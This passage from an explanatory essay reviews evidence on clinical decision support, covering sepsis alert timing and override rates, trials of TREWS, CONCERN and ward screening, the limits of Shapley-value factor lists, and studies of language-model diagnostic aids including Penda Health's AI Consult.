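Tuttle's time limit may be too strict on early alerts. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis. Tuttle's analysis counts an alert nine hours before onset as false, but such an alert would come only two hours before these clinicians wanted to treat. The typical correct alert in Tuttle's study came two hours before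 onset, about five hours after they would have started antibiotics.

Clinicians dismiss many kinds of alert. They overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, according to *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006). Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*).

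Most of these alerts are false, so a high override rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. The danger is that staff stop looking at alerts before they can tell which ones are true. If staff in the 2021 study had checked a random 13% of the flagged patients, they would have seen about 110 of the 843 flagged patients who had sepsis, or 4% of all patients with sepsis.

### Effects on patients

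Clinicians responded much better to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry et al., 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. The system flagged 82% of sepsis cases.

A companion study by Adams and colleagues (2022) covered 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, a relative reduction of about 19%.

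All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares a prompt response with a late response or none. Clinicians probably respond sooner on well-staffed wards and to patients whose sepsis is easy to recognise, and these patients might have done better even without TREWS. The study therefore can't show how many deaths the software prevented.

Randomised trials provide better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two in which alerts sped up treatment. In one, with 598 emergency patients with sepsis, an alert that also went to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In the other, at a Thai hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%.

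*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with 60,055 patients in Saudi Arabia. Wards switched on the alerts in random order, and 14.6% of patients had an alert. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with screening. The alerts used a simple rule based on blood pressure, breathing rate and alertness, so a hospital may not need a sophisticated model to benefit.

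A score based on clinicians' suspicion can also help if it reaches somebody who doesn't yet share that suspicion. The nurse who orders a lactate test for the woman after her operation learns nothing from a higher score, but a doctor on another floor might. The CONCERN system is designed to share nurses' suspicion in this way. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that nurses check more often on patients they are worried about, and that CONCERN uses the frequency and timing of these checks to calculate an hourly risk score for the whole team. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial that randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital deaths were 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

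Evidence on Epic's own deterioration score is weaker. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that deaths among high-risk patients at 11 of its hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the score began alerting rapid response teams, which bring intensive-care specialists to the ward. The teams attended 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%. The odds of death fell by 24%, or 18% after adjustment for risk, so part of the improvement came from a healthier mix of patients. Staff training and other changes over the same period may also have contributed. The study's senior author credited the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

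### Whether a list of factors works like a region mark

Many risk models list the factors that raised a patient's score. *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* (Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built for a hospital in Brisbane. The model predicts whether a patient's vital signs will cross the hospital's existing alarm limits in the next two to eight hours, and it shows the ten factors that contributed most to the prediction.

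The display uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. Suppose a model gives an average patient a risk of 3%. Fever alone would raise it to 5%, a fast pulse alone to 6%, and both together to 12%. If we add fever first, it contributes 2 points and the pulse 7. If we add the pulse first, it contributes 3 points and fever 6. Averaging the two orders gives 4 points for fever and 5 for the pulse, which add up to the 9-point rise.

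This calculation explains the model's output but not why the woman has a fever or a fast pulse. Pain and a normal reaction to surgery can cause both, and the list would be the same as if she had sepsis. When software draws a box on a radiograph, the reader can look inside it for a nodule. A clinician can also check a listed pulse of 115, but confirming it doesn't settle whether she has sepsis.

A list of the factors behind a score is still useful for spotting bad data, such as a mistyped pulse. It can also show that the score depends on the clinicians' own suspicion. If "lactate test ordered" is at the top, the nurse who ordered the test knows to give the alert little weight.

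Brankovic and colleagues suggest that a list of the main factors can point to a cause. One patient's list included slow breathing and low oxygen, which they interpret as a possible effect of too much opioid medication. They did not test whether clinicians would reach the right diagnosis from the display. Their reported 100% sensitivity covers only the groups the model had already classed as high-risk, so it leaves out patients the model missed.

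Experiments with similar displays give little reason to expect better decisions. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs et al., 2021), 220 clinicians chose treatments for written cases of depression, some of which came with a recommended drug and an explanation. The recommendations did not improve the clinicians' choices overall. Wrong recommendations with a short, easily understood explanation led to worse choices than no recommendation.

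In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose treatment doses for simulated patients. AI recommendations strongly influenced the doses, but adding an explanation made no further difference. Doctors who said they found the explanations useful were no more likely to be influenced by them. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman and colleagues studied 24 intensive-care clinicians and found that explanations generally increased their confidence in AI advice on sepsis treatment.

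These experiments tested treatment advice, so a list of what triggered a sepsis alert might work differently. According to a doctor quoted by the American Medical Association, the TREWS researchers think clinicians adopted the system because it showed what had triggered each alert. But *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, based on interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS, found that trust came largely from experience with the system and colleagues' endorsement, and did not require a deep understanding of how it worked. Neither source compares TREWS with and without the list.

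### Diagnoses and error warnings from language models

A risk score warns that something may be wrong, while a language model can read the notes and suggest a diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports an early trial that gave 50 physicians written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual reference sources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, yet the physicians who could use it gained little.

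In a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), 70 clinicians worked through cases with a language model that compared its analysis with theirs. They scored 85% when they saw the model's analysis before giving their own, 82% when they saw it afterwards, and 75% with conventional resources. Clinicians who committed to an answer first therefore kept most of the benefit, whereas the prostate MRI readers who did so rarely changed their minds.

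Wrong AI suggestions can considerably worsen physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group received correct advice on all six cases and scored 85%. The other received wrong advice on three of the six and scored 73%. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the wrong advice lowered the average score on the cases where it appeared by about 23 points.

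All three trials used written cases, in which someone has already selected the relevant facts. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, tested a language model with real patients. Penda's earlier decision trees, built into its health record, reminded clinicians about common conditions but could not cover the variety of patients clinicians saw. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, describes the replacement, AI Consult.

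AI Consult checks the clinician's notes and decisions during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. Only a red warning interrupts the clinician, who can still disregard the advice. Penda chose this design partly to avoid alert fatigue. The design resembles PRAIM's safety net, which appeared only after the radiologist had called a suspicious mammogram normal.

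The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others did not. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. By the study's estimate, using it at all of Penda's clinics would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

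Clinicians' response to the warnings also changed. Early in the study, more than a third of visits ended with a red warning unresolved. Among clinicians with the tool, this share fell to about a fifth after Penda began coaching them and tracking its use. It changed little among the other clinicians, whose warnings stayed hidden. Because AI Consult decides what counts as red, the drop measures agreement with the software and is not independent evidence of better care.

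The physicians' reviews are more persuasive, but the physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written down. AI Consult also prompts clinicians to complete their notes, so some of the apparent reduction in errors may come from more complete notes rather than better care.

The effect on patients is uncertain. When Penda later contacted patients, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so any benefit is hard to detect. To confirm a difference of half a percentage point, a trial would need roughly 25,000 patients in each group, which is more than the total number who answered in the Penda study.
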